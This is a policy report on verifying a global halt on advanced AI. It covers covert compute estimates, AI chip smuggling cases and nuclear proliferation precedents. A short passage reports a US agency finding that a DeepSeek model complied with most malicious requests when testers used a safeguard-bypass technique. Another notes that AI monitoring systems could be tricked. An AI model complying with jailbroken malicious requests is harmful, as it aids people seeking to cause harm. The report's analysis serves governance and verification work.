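MIRI expects the hidden stock of chips to shrink as they wear out, although it knows of no good estimate of how fast. Better algorithms would counteract this by getting more out of the remaining chips. If algorithmic efficiency improved by 50 per cent a year, a third of the chips would have to fail annually to keep the project's effective computing power from growing. If efficiency tripled each year, as it has historically, two-thirds would have to fail.

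In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario meant as a recommendation. In the scenario, the United States and China place nearly all AI chips in data centres that each side can audit, then let AI advance under a shared ceiling and delay superintelligence until 2040. In one branch, China cheats and builds a covert project under a hydroelectric dam.

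The model starts from the amount of compute on each side. The covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, roughly half of them used for AI research and development. The hidden researchers therefore have about one two-hundredth of the visible developers' research compute. The AI Futures Project regards compute as a key driver of progress, so it expects the covert project to advance very slowly.

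Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, reports that investigators would trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. It says a project with the remaining 1.5 per cent would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and gain a decisive advantage. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the same plan, say that about 99 per cent of the relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare, and that a project using smuggled chips could not keep up.

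Half a million chips is 0.25 per cent of 200 million, not 1.5 per cent. The figures agree if the 1.5 per cent refers to a smaller world stock of about 33 million, presumably the stock that existed when China hid the chips.

The AI Futures Project gives a verbal judgement on detection. It is very confident that no such project exists by 2040, because it expects better lie detectors and ways to monitor AI without exposing private data. Even without these technologies, it thinks somebody would very likely discover a project of this size, though it is less sure. The "north of a decade" figure comes from a model, and team members had differing intuitions about covert projects and disagreed about the model's inputs. The team says that substantial uncertainty remains and that further work could significantly improve the analysis.

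The result also depends on the kind of agreement. Under Plan A, visible developers keep improving their models, so a covert project has rivals with better models and far more chips. Under a complete halt, the visible frontier stops advancing. A covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage over rivals with 100 million, but it might gain a large one in a world that had dismantled its AI chip industry.

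Plan A has a different weakness. It requires developers to publish their research ideas so that nobody can hide a dangerous breakthrough, but a covert project could read those ideas too. To limit this, the plan relies on additional compute for most of its progress and is meant to slow the discovery of new algorithms.

Critics who replied to the AI Futures Project's announcement doubt that this is enough. One argued that researchers will probably find a way to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. This critic wanted to restrict advanced research to people with security clearances and to place Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories. Another answered that both governments would then learn of such a method and could each use it in secret. A defender of the plan discounted small laboratories, saying that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Gundlach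 and colleagues found a similar figure, 88 per cent, but it describes where the benefits of past inventions appeared and does not show that the inventors needed large clusters.

### Finding the people

MIRI counts about 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies and about 70,000 people at the main AI conferences. It thinks frontier progress depends critically on a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds. If so, inspectors could track the most important researchers by name and investigate when several disappeared from public work.

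Scher lists 28 possible ways to verify a ban on research. He expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective against covert projects. He would pay whistleblowers rewards modeled on an American financial scheme, which has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010, and offer them and their families asylum. Inspectors could interview researchers and search their files, since research usually leaves a written record of ideas and experiments. Police could also pose as recruiters for a secret project to catch people willing to join.

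Scientists have not shown that polygraphs are reliable for screening. The AI Futures Project is confident that no covert project would exist by 2040, partly because it assumes much better lie detection, which does not exist yet.

Known companies are easier to watch. Governments could station full-time auditors inside them, as the American nuclear regulator has done at every power plant it oversees since 1978. AI systems could check the companies' code and experiment logs and report only what looked like forbidden research, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would need to make sure the companies submitted everything and nobody had tricked the AI systems.

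These checks would also make it harder for a covert project to use a legal cluster. Under the draft treaty, inspectors review training runs above 10²² FLOP and allow only approved methods, so an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research. A hidden team could still develop new methods on a few chips, but it would need its own large hidden cluster to test them at scale.

Scher guesses that criminal penalties and stigma would leave only 1 to 10 per cent of today's research effort. This fits private evaders better than states, because a government would protect researchers in its own secret programme, and they might risk more by refusing to take part than by joining. Scher suggests that national leaders publicly declare participation a serious offence even when a superior has ordered it. That could encourage some insiders to talk, but it would do little if the leaders themselves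 had approved the project.

### When AI systems do the research

Searching for the people behind a covert project is less useful if it needs few of them. In November 2025, MIRI believed that people did most AI research and that AI systems were not good enough to drive it. By June 2026, Scher expected AI systems to do a substantial share of the work, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement took effect. Interviews and rewards for informants would then reach only the few people who ran or supplied the hidden site.

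An evader could copy an AI system that is a capable researcher at almost no cost, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. In Scher's view, enforcers have one advantage because intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. But enforcers can monitor only the AI systems running on chips they know about.

AI researchers would still need chips for their experiments, and for training the models that used their discoveries. A common model treats capability as the product of algorithmic quality and training compute:

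C = A × T

If this model is right, a covert project would gain as much from a hundredfold improvement in its algorithms as from a hundred times as many chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that Gundlach and colleagues' results contradict the model. In an extreme alternative, better algorithms raise capability only while the developer has enough training compute to use them, so a hidden project would eventually stall until it obtained more chips.

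The same uncertainty affects the estimate of more than a decade in Plan A. Suppose research speed is proportional to compute raised to the power p, and the covert project has 1/200 of the visible developers' research compute. Work that takes the visible developers six months would take the covert project 100 years if p is 1, seven years if p is 0.5, and just under two years if p is 0.25. These values of p are illustrative. According to Scher, nobody has publicly established how far compute limits frontier research, and studies of automated research disagree.

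The date of the ban therefore matters a great deal. Scher and colleagues designed their treaty to take effect before anyone had trained an AI that could automate AI research. If such a model already existed, they say, governments would need more invasive measures, because they would have to control its use as well as the training of new models. To delay such models, Scher suggests limiting computer code to 5 per cent of a model's training data and requiring low scores on tests of AI research. If developers built them anyway, governments could try to keep the weights from spreading, but he does not expect companies' security to withstand a well-resourced state.

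## Smuggling of AI chips since 2022

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and smugglers have kept sending them there. These export controls are the only restriction on AI with a substantial record of evasion. They are much narrower than a ban on advanced AI, because they limit which chips exporters may sell but don't restrict what Chinese developers train on the chips they have.

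### What the controls forbid

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its first controls on advanced computing chips on 7 October 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Exporters need a BIS licence to send China chips above certain performance limits. Nvidia kept selling slower versions that complied with the limits, such as the H800, until BIS tightened the rule in October 2023. The US began requiring a licence for a later compliant chip, the H20, in April 2025. It lifted that restriction in July, but China then restricted H20 imports.

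BIS has since loosened some of its rules and tightened others. Until January 2026, it presumed that it would refuse licences for advanced chips bound for China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then introduced case-by-case review for certain chips. One condition caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the quantity sold for use in the United States. In November, BIS added licence requirements for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw an unacceptable risk of diversion (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026).

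China never agreed to the US export controls, and Epoch AI notes that selling controlled chips is legal inside the country. Those evading the controls are therefore mainly the traders who smuggle the chips into China. A Chinese company that buys from them apparently breaks no Chinese law.

### Smuggling and renting

Most known smugglers hide where the chips are going. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the usual method. A front company in a third country, generally in East or Southeast Asia, buys the chips as if for its own use and then ships them to China. In one case, a company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million through a Malaysian front company.

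Renting computing power abroad differs from smuggling because the chips never enter China. In March 2025, Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, to build AI models in data centres there and take the models home (Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal). US rules generally permitted such rentals until November 2026. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 were available to rent, though Chinese firms used only part of this capacity.

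BIS now treats renting as exploiting a gap in the rule, though whether it does depends on what the rule's drafters meant to stop. When BIS released the November rule, it said the aim was to ensure that existing restrictions "cannot be circumvented through remote computing arrangements", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to provide chips to any data centre that gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than the equivalent of about 750 H100s.

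That threshold is high compared with the limits in the proposed bans. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, 750 H100s would exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 39 days. But rented chips are in a building whose owner knows who is paying for them, so a government that had joined a ban could inspect them far more easily than smuggled ones.

### How many chips

CNAS (2023) guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or possibly a few thousand, would be smuggled into China that year. For 2024, Grunewald and Fist give a median estimate of 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

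One model of the black market is based on estimates of, among other things, how many vendors were selling banned chips and how many chips each sold in a year. Epoch AI, which reused these inputs, gives ranges of 38 to 150 vendors and 204 to 12,000 chips per vendor. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of these ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips per vendor, which gives a total of 120,000 chips a year. This total is very uncertain because nobody knows how many chips a typical vendor sells.

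Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s. Some of the listings were probably fake, and larger deals would not have appeared there.

Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 combines a model of the Chinese market with a count from the export side. For the count, Epoch listed publicly alleged cases totalling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduced the total for allegations that might be false or exaggerated, and increased it for undetected smuggling. It assumes that a quarter of smuggling is detected, with a possible range of 10 to 80 per cent. This central figure draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud because no direct measurement exists.

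Two alleged schemes, one involving servers from Super Micro and the other chips imported by the company Megaspeed, make up nearly 90 per cent of the listed total. If either allegation is badly wrong, the export-side estimate would change a lot.

Epoch AI estimates that 480,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled in 2025, three times its figure for 2024. The number of chips grew by only about two-thirds, because smugglers had switched to more powerful models. Adding the newsletter ChinaTalk's figure for 2025 to the CNAS figure for 2024 gives a separate two-year estimate of 452,000. The agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because both later estimates build on the CNAS model.

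Trade records offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Countries' trade records can disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap this large is consistent with large-scale smuggling through one transit country.

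Buyers do not seem to have paid much for secrecy. Grunewald and Fist report that smuggled chips cost little more than chips sold legally in the United States and arrived within weeks. Epoch AI suggests that resale prices were higher, perhaps 1.5 to 2 times what the server maker charged, but even a doubled price would not stop a well-funded developer.

### Three prosecutions

By December 2026, the US Justice Department had brought at least five cases against 14 defendants, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

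The largest case concerns servers made by Super Micro Computer, a California company. In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder, a sales manager and a contractor with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of equipment to China, starting around October 2023. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million of it to China, but Epoch AI reads other passages as implying that at least half of the equipment arrived there.

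BIS had blocked shipments to the front company long before the charges became public. Inspections were less effective. Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers in August 2025, enough to hold about 17,000 chips at eight per server. Prosecutors allege that the team was looking at non-working dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China. They say the defendants also used dummies to deceive a Commerce Department officer that December. A chip registry with location checks would have been harder to evade than a server count.

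The contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in autumn 2026 (The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*), and a court will sentence him in September 2027. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and the sales manager remains at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia.

A smaller case, Operation Gatekeeper, became public in December 2025. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling H100s and H200s (Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025)). Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of the chips between October 2024 and May 2025, according to FOX 4's *Feds say Houston-linked ‘Operation Gatekeeper’ broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline*. Based on the plea deal, Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s as having reached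 China. At roughly $25,000 each, the price in another case on Epoch AI's list, they would be worth about $44 million, so the $160 million may include many chips that never arrived.

Authorities had detained some of the equipment in transit. Prosecutors accuse the head of a Virginia IT company of helping to invent a cover story to get it released. He and a third man have pleaded not guilty. On the day the Justice Department announced the case, the government decided to allow sales to China of the H200, the same model as many of the smuggled chips (The Wire China).

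In the third case, police arrested Greg Lui, who owns a Californian computer company, on 1 October 2026. Prosecutors allege, but have not proven, that he used false paperwork to send more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. One order was for 27 H100 servers, at about $7.6 million (NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*). At that price, and with eight chips per server, $300 million would buy around 8,500 H100s.

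Hsu's guilty plea became public seven months after the last shipments in his case. The alleged Super Micro scheme had been running for more than two years when prosecutors filed charges, and Lui was arrested about two years after the shipments in his case. These gaps overstate how long the schemes stayed secret, since investigators usually learn of a crime well before they charge anyone. But the comparison leaves out schemes that nobody has discovered.

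Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, has been accused of smuggling Nvidia chips into China, and the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Two years after the investigation began, the location of some 50,000 chips is still in dispute. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he believed people were smuggling computers with his company's chips into China, but that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed had done so (The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026)).

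### What the smuggled chips could train

Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips equals about a third of China's total AI computing power, with a range from about a fifth to more than half. Grunewald and Fist estimate that 10 per cent of the training compute China acquired in 2024 was smuggled, with a range of 1 to 40 per cent. China's total is also uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates it from demand, and changing its assumption about the share of chips running at any moment by one percentage point changes the total by about 186,000 H100-equivalents.

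For a ban, the absolute numbers matter more than the share. The table uses the same assumptions as the earlier one for hidden sites.

| Chips | H100-equivalents | FLOP in one year | Proposed training limits passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hao Global, reached China | 1,776 | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁴, 10²⁵ |
| Lui, estimated from the alleged value | 8,500 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁴, 10²⁵ |
| Super Micro, if everything arrived | 141,000 | 1.8 × 10²⁷ | 10²⁴, 10²⁵, 10²⁷ |
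| All smuggling to the end of 2025, median estimate | 660,000 | 8.3 × 10²⁷ | 10²⁴, 10²⁵, 10²⁷ |

The last two rows assume that one project controls all the chips, but the smuggled chips probably went to many buyers. One vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Even 250 H100s would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under four months. Ordinary brokers could therefore already supply enough chips to violate the strictest proposed limit, and the largest alleged scheme could supply enough to violate the loosest.

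### Why a global halt could go differently

Smuggling was easy in some respects because Nvidia made more chips every year and could legally sell them in countries near China. Smugglers had to divert only a few per cent of a huge trade. A halt that stopped chip production, or tracked each chip from the factory, would leave them much less to divert.

Smugglers also faced very few enforcers. Grunewald and Fist report that BIS had $55 million for export enforcement in 2024 and six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. They estimate that the profits from three smuggling cases exceeded that budget. American law gave sellers little reason to look closely at their customers, because exporters face criminal penalties only if they break the rules wilfully. BIS had little power to investigate once the chips were in China, whereas China would have to admit inspectors if it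 joined the draft treaty.

These differences suggest that a serious treaty would stop more evasion than export controls have, but others suggest the opposite. CNAS found in 2023 that smuggling looked like the work of independent entrepreneurs rather than sophisticated state-backed networks, whereas a government running a covert AI project could use its intelligence services. It also might not need to smuggle any chips if it hid those already on its territory when the ban began. The smuggling record is therefore much better evidence about private traders under weak enforcement than about a determined state.

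### Developers and their safety work

Chinese developers have good reason to want American chips. By Grunewald and Fist's count, they had trained only two of 22 notable Chinese models on Chinese chips by 2025. They did not necessarily train the other 20 on smuggled chips. DeepSeek developed its V3 and R1 models on H800s, which were legal to buy until October 2023.

In December 2025, the news site The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was using smuggled Nvidia chips to develop its next model. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this. The three prosecutions do not establish whether the report is true, because the charges focus on brokers and front companies. Prosecutors say Lui's customers included the Chinese government (Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*), and the buyer of the 2,400 H100s sent through Malaysia made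 electrical appliances. Although large-scale smuggling is well established, it is unclear what it has contributed to any particular AI model.

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, reported on an updated version of DeepSeek's R1. When testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, the model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. But the original R1 was developed using legally bought chips, so the result is not evidence that developers who use smuggled chips take less care.

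The DeepSeek case is also weak evidence about covert projects. DeepSeek releases its models openly, which is why an American agency could test this model, and it has customers and a reputation to lose. If it used smuggled chips, it hid the source of its hardware but still operated publicly. A covert project would also have to hide its models, so outsiders could not find their faults. A fairer test would compare Chinese developers who used smuggled chips with similar developers who did not, but no such comparison appears to exist.

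## Secret nuclear programmes

The evidence on chip smuggling mostly concerns private traders. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty provides the longest record of governments evading a ban.

### What the treaty lets inspectors see

The treaty allows five countries to keep nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire them but may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, which gives some cover to a member that cheats. A bomb needs either plutonium, which forms inside reactors, or highly enriched uranium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for weapons.

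Members without nuclear weapons must sign a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They must declare all their holdings of certain nuclear materials and the related facilities (Congressional Research Service, *Iran's Nuclear Program*, 2026). Inspectors then visit the declared facilities to measure the material, take samples, and check seals and cameras. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), the agency aims for at least a 90 per cent chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material.

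Before the 1990s, inspectors had no comparable way to check facilities that a government had not declared. The Additional Protocol of 1997, an optional extra agreement, was meant to fill this gap. A state that adopts it must also report its uranium mines, its nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, the factories that make enrichment equipment, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take samples anywhere else in the country, but a state that cannot admit them only has to make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy them another way.

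Even with these powers, inspectors need to know where to look. Baker finds that they learn of suspect sites mainly through tips from national intelligence services, and that the agency has no thorough process of its own for finding such sites. He also finds that the older system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, while the system with the protocol has no known major failure. The newer system's record is weaker evidence than it seems, because a government that plans to cheat can refuse to sign the protocol, and some failures may have gone undetected.

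### Iraq's hidden enrichment plants

Iraq ratified the treaty in 1969. In June 1981, Israel bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was not yet running. Iraqi scientists cited in NTI's *Iraq Nuclear Overview* said that the attack led their government to switch from openly acquiring the means to make plutonium to secretly enriching uranium at undeclared sites.

Jay Davis and David Kay served on the inspection teams that went to Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. In *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, they estimate that the country's nuclear programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, and that its equipment and labour between 1981 and 1991 were worth $5 billion to $10 billion.

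Much of Iraq's early work took place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that IAEA inspectors visited twice a year. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) reports that they inspected little more than a quarter of the site. Elsewhere on the site, Iraqi engineers built several generations of enrichment equipment. The agency could request a special inspection, but it had never done so anywhere, and no member government had given it data to justify one in Iraq. Iraq also secretly made a few grams of plutonium inside the inspected area, in a reactor under safeguards.

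Iraq's main enrichment method was one that the United States had abandoned in the 1940s, so almost nobody was looking for it. Davis and Kay consider this a major error by intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts. Export controls did not cover the materials for the method. Iraq ordered large iron parts from Europe in a rough form that would not arouse suspicion, then finished them at home. It had considered another method but dropped it, partly because buying the supplies might have attracted attention. Secrecy therefore influenced Iraq's choice of technology, although cheap electricity also made the old method attractive.

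The industrial plant stood at Tarmiya, 45 kilometres north of Baghdad, and had a 175 MW substation, which is more power than Scher and Thiergart expect a hidden site with 100,000 H100s to need. Iraq fed the site through an underground power line and put up no visible air defences or rows of fences, because the surrounding area was closed to outsiders. During the war, American planners thought the site might be a missile factory or a plant for enriching uranium in fast-spinning centrifuges. They learned how important it was by luck, when a plane diverted from another mission hit the largest building with a few rockets and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out.

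Satellite coverage is far better now than it was in 1991, but foreign governments did fail to recognise the purpose of Tarmiya, a site with a very large power supply.

### How inspectors uncovered the programme

After losing the Gulf War, Iraq had to accept a United Nations resolution that gave inspectors access to any site. In April 1991 it denied having any material usable in nuclear weapons. The first inspectors arrived in May and found stripped buildings, burned records, and rubble brought in to cover the traces. They also noticed that the site at Tarmiya, which Iraq said was a transformer factory, had a far larger electrical supply than such a factory would need.

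During that visit, a man defected from Iraq and said he had worked as an engineer on a huge enrichment project. Veterans of the Manhattan Project then studied the inspectors' photographs of Tarmiya, and the site's purpose became much clearer.

Inspectors still needed proof. On 23 June they saw crated equipment through the fence of a military base, but guards kept them out for three days, and by then the base was empty. On 28 June they arrived at another base without warning. Guards stopped them again, but two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw about 100 trucks leaving through the back. Colleagues drove around the base and photographed the convoy while Iraqi security men shot at them. Iraq declared its enrichment programmes on 7 July. Eleven days later the IAEA's board found it in violation of its safeguards agreement, according to an agency brochure in the Laka Foundation archive.

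Iraq had hidden its nuclear work for about nine years. Davis and Kay estimate in their article that it was 18 to 30 months away from having enough material for a bomb. That estimate assumes the Tarmiya plant would have worked as designed, and they say nobody knows whether it would have. Only 8 of the 70 machines planned for the plant's main hall were running when the Gulf War began, and they were performing well below their design targets.

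Access to every site did not give inspectors in Iraq a full account either. Hussein Kamel, the general who had overseen Iraq's weapons programmes, defected in August 1995. Iraq then handed over more than 500,000 pages of hidden documents, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium*. In talks that month, Iraqi officials also told the IAEA about a plan, begun soon after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, that could have become a crash programme. Inspectors had missed the plan during four years of the most intrusive inspections ever attempted.

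Iraq's near-success led governments to change the rules. Previously, a state did not have to give inspectors the design of a new facility until 180 days before nuclear material arrived there. The modified rule requires the design as soon as a government decides to build, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Governments also began to share intelligence with the agency, whose directors had previously refused to work with spies. The Additional Protocol followed in 1997.

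### Iran, Libya, Syria and North Korea

The table lists Iraq alongside the other known cases. Most starting dates are approximate, and foreign intelligence agencies often knew something before the public did.

| Programme | Start of secret work | Exposure | What gave it away | Weapon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iraq, enrichment | 1982 | 1991 | defector and inspectors, after a lost war | no |
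| Iran, enrichment including Natanz | 1985 | 2002 | exile group | none known |
| Iran, Fordow | 2006 | 2009 | foreign intelligence | none known |
| Libya, enrichment | 1995 | 2003 | foreign intelligence about its supplier | no |
| Syria, reactor | 2001 | 2007 | Israeli intelligence | no |
| North Korea, plutonium | 1989 | 1992 | inspectors' samples | tested in 2006 |

These programmes stayed hidden for three to seventeen years. North Korea's was the only one exposed by routine inspection. Its government had declared it had separated plutonium once, but particles in the inspectors' samples showed it had done so several times. In 2010, after leaving the treaty, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a modern enrichment plant that outsiders had not known about.

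Libya and Iran both bought from Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had taken centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s. His network sold designs, as well as parts made by workshops in several countries, including a factory in Malaysia. Buying from him saved customers years of development, but a spy inside the network could learn about all of them. In October 2003, American and British officials had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya stopped and searched. Libya was already negotiating with both countries, and it gave up its programme that December. By then it had bought parts for thousands of centrifuges but had run only a handful.

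Syria built its reactor in the desert near the Euphrates, inside a building designed to look like something else. Israel bombed it in September 2007, before it started operating. Syria cleared the ruins and put up a new building, but IAEA inspectors who visited the next year still found particles of processed uranium. The agency concluded in 2011 that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor. The case is still open, and the EEAS's *EU Statement* welcomes recent contacts between Syria and the agency to clear up what the Assad government did.

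South Africa is a useful check on the selection effect because its government revealed the programme itself. It built six bombs, dismantled them, and disclosed this publicly in 1993. Foreign governments had suspected a weapons programme since at least 1977, when a Soviet satellite spotted a test site, but they did not know how far it had got. South Africa had not yet joined the treaty when it built the bombs, so it was not evading the treaty's rules, but its case shows that a fairly small state could keep finished weapons secret for about a decade.

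### What inspectors can verify in Iran now

An Iranian exile group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, while it was still under construction. Under the 180-day rule, Iran could argue that it did not yet have to declare the plant, but it had also hidden uranium imports and enrichment experiments, which it did have to report. The second plant, Fordow, was inside a mountain. Iran told the IAEA about it in September 2009, days before the American, British and French leaders announced that their intelligence services had found it.

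Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, and inspectors have not seen its centrifuge workshops since. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and began attacking again in February 2026. At the IAEA board's November meeting, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said that in the previous quarter inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station in Iran (Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

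Before the attacks, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. That could be enough for up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further (La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026)). Nobody outside Iran can now say where the uranium is. The agency does not even know the exact location of a plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing began (Libnanews' *Iran* (2026)).

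Grossi told the UN Security Council in October that his agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities. This is useful evidence about known sites but reveals little about unknown ones. Still, Libnanews rightly points out that failure to verify the stockpile is not evidence that Iran has diverted it.

Iran's case suggests that military strikes, which the draft AI treaty also allows, can leave enforcers unable to monitor what survives. Strikes also give a government another reason to hide its sites. Iran's nuclear chief says Iran built underground because Israel and the United States were threatening to attack, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Even if that is not the whole reason, an inspector who finds a buried facility in a threatened country cannot assume it is for making weapons.

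### Why these programmes were slow

Secret nuclear programmes have often taken far longer than outsiders expected. According to the political scientist Jacques Hymans in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), all seven countries that began a serious weapons project before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three succeeded, and they took about seventeen years.

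Hymans mainly blames management. He argues that in states with weak institutions, rulers interfere with their scientists, reward loyalty over competence and set impossible deadlines. In *Unclear Physics* (2016), a study of Iraq and Libya, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer also blames weak institutions, but she argues that Saddam Hussein interfered less than people assume and that his scientists could hide delays because the state was bad at checking their work. Libya was in a worse position because Muammar Gaddafi had dismantled so much of the state that the programme lacked engineers who could assemble what it bought.

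If either explanation is right, these failures are weak evidence that secrecy itself slows a project down. The American and Soviet bomb projects of the 1940s were secret, and both succeeded within a few years. Both governments had large budgets and many good scientists, and no treaty restricted what they could buy. The states most able to run a covert AI project today, the United States and China, look much more like those two governments than like Libya.

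### Wrong estimates and false alarms

Before 1991, foreign governments badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme. In 2002 the American government made the opposite mistake. It told the public that Iraq was rebuilding the programme, and used this as one of its main arguments for invading in March 2003.

The inspectors had been closer to the truth. In early 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that no key nuclear disarmament issues had been outstanding when inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, according to the text on ReliefWeb. It still had questions about past work. After the invasion, Dawn reported that Iraqi scientists had confirmed there had been no nuclear weapons programme for over a decade. That October, the IAEA also reported finding no evidence of one.

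Iraq had lied so thoroughly in 1991 that its government was hard to believe in 2002, which helps explain the error. An evader that stops may therefore have trouble proving that it has stopped. A smaller mistake in 1992 led to little more than an inspection. UN officials suspected that Iraq had an underground plutonium reactor at a site north of Baghdad. Inspectors searched the site and the surrounding area, and a United Nations document records that they found no underground facility of any kind.

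### How much doubt to accept

No inspection system can prove that a country has nothing hidden. The IAEA said this about Iraq in the late 1990s, and said that how much uncertainty to accept was a policy judgement.

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites on Soviet territory. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the Americans asked for seven. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that each number reflected how much doubt a government would tolerate rather than the science. The Soviets also saw every inspection as a chance for the Americans to spy.

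If 70 suspicious tremors occurred each year, one of them a secret test, and inspectors chose sites at random, they would have a 4 per cent chance of catching the test with three inspections a year and a 10 per cent chance with seven. Over ten years of such cheating, the chance of catching at least one test would be about 35 per cent with three inspections and 65 per cent with seven. Real inspectors would choose better than at random, but neither offer would have made detection nearly certain. The science could not settle whether a 35 per cent risk of exposure would deter a government, because that depends on the consequences the government would face.

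The two sides never resolved their disagreement. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but left underground tests legal. Opponents of a full ban had also warned that the Soviets could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The technique was real, but how well it would work depended on uncertain assumptions, and each side of the debate chose the ones that suited it. Daley expects the same from opponents of an AI agreement, who can treat every imaginable evasion as proof that the agreement can't be verified.

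### Mayak and Windscale

Two accidents in the autumn of 1957 allow a rough comparison of safety under different degrees of secrecy. Both happened at state plants that made plutonium for weapons. Neither plant was breaking a ban, so the comparison cannot show how illegality affects safety.

On 29 September 1957, a tank of liquid radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a Soviet plant beside a closed city in the Urals that did not appear on maps. The tank's cooling had failed, and the waste dried out and heated up until the chemicals in it exploded. The tank's instruments were too poor to warn the operators in time. The explosion spread about 2 million curies of radioactivity over a strip some 300 kilometres long. The authorities evacuated more than 10,000 people without telling them why, and most were not moved until months later. Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, described the accident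 in a British magazine in 1976. The Soviet government admitted it in 1989.

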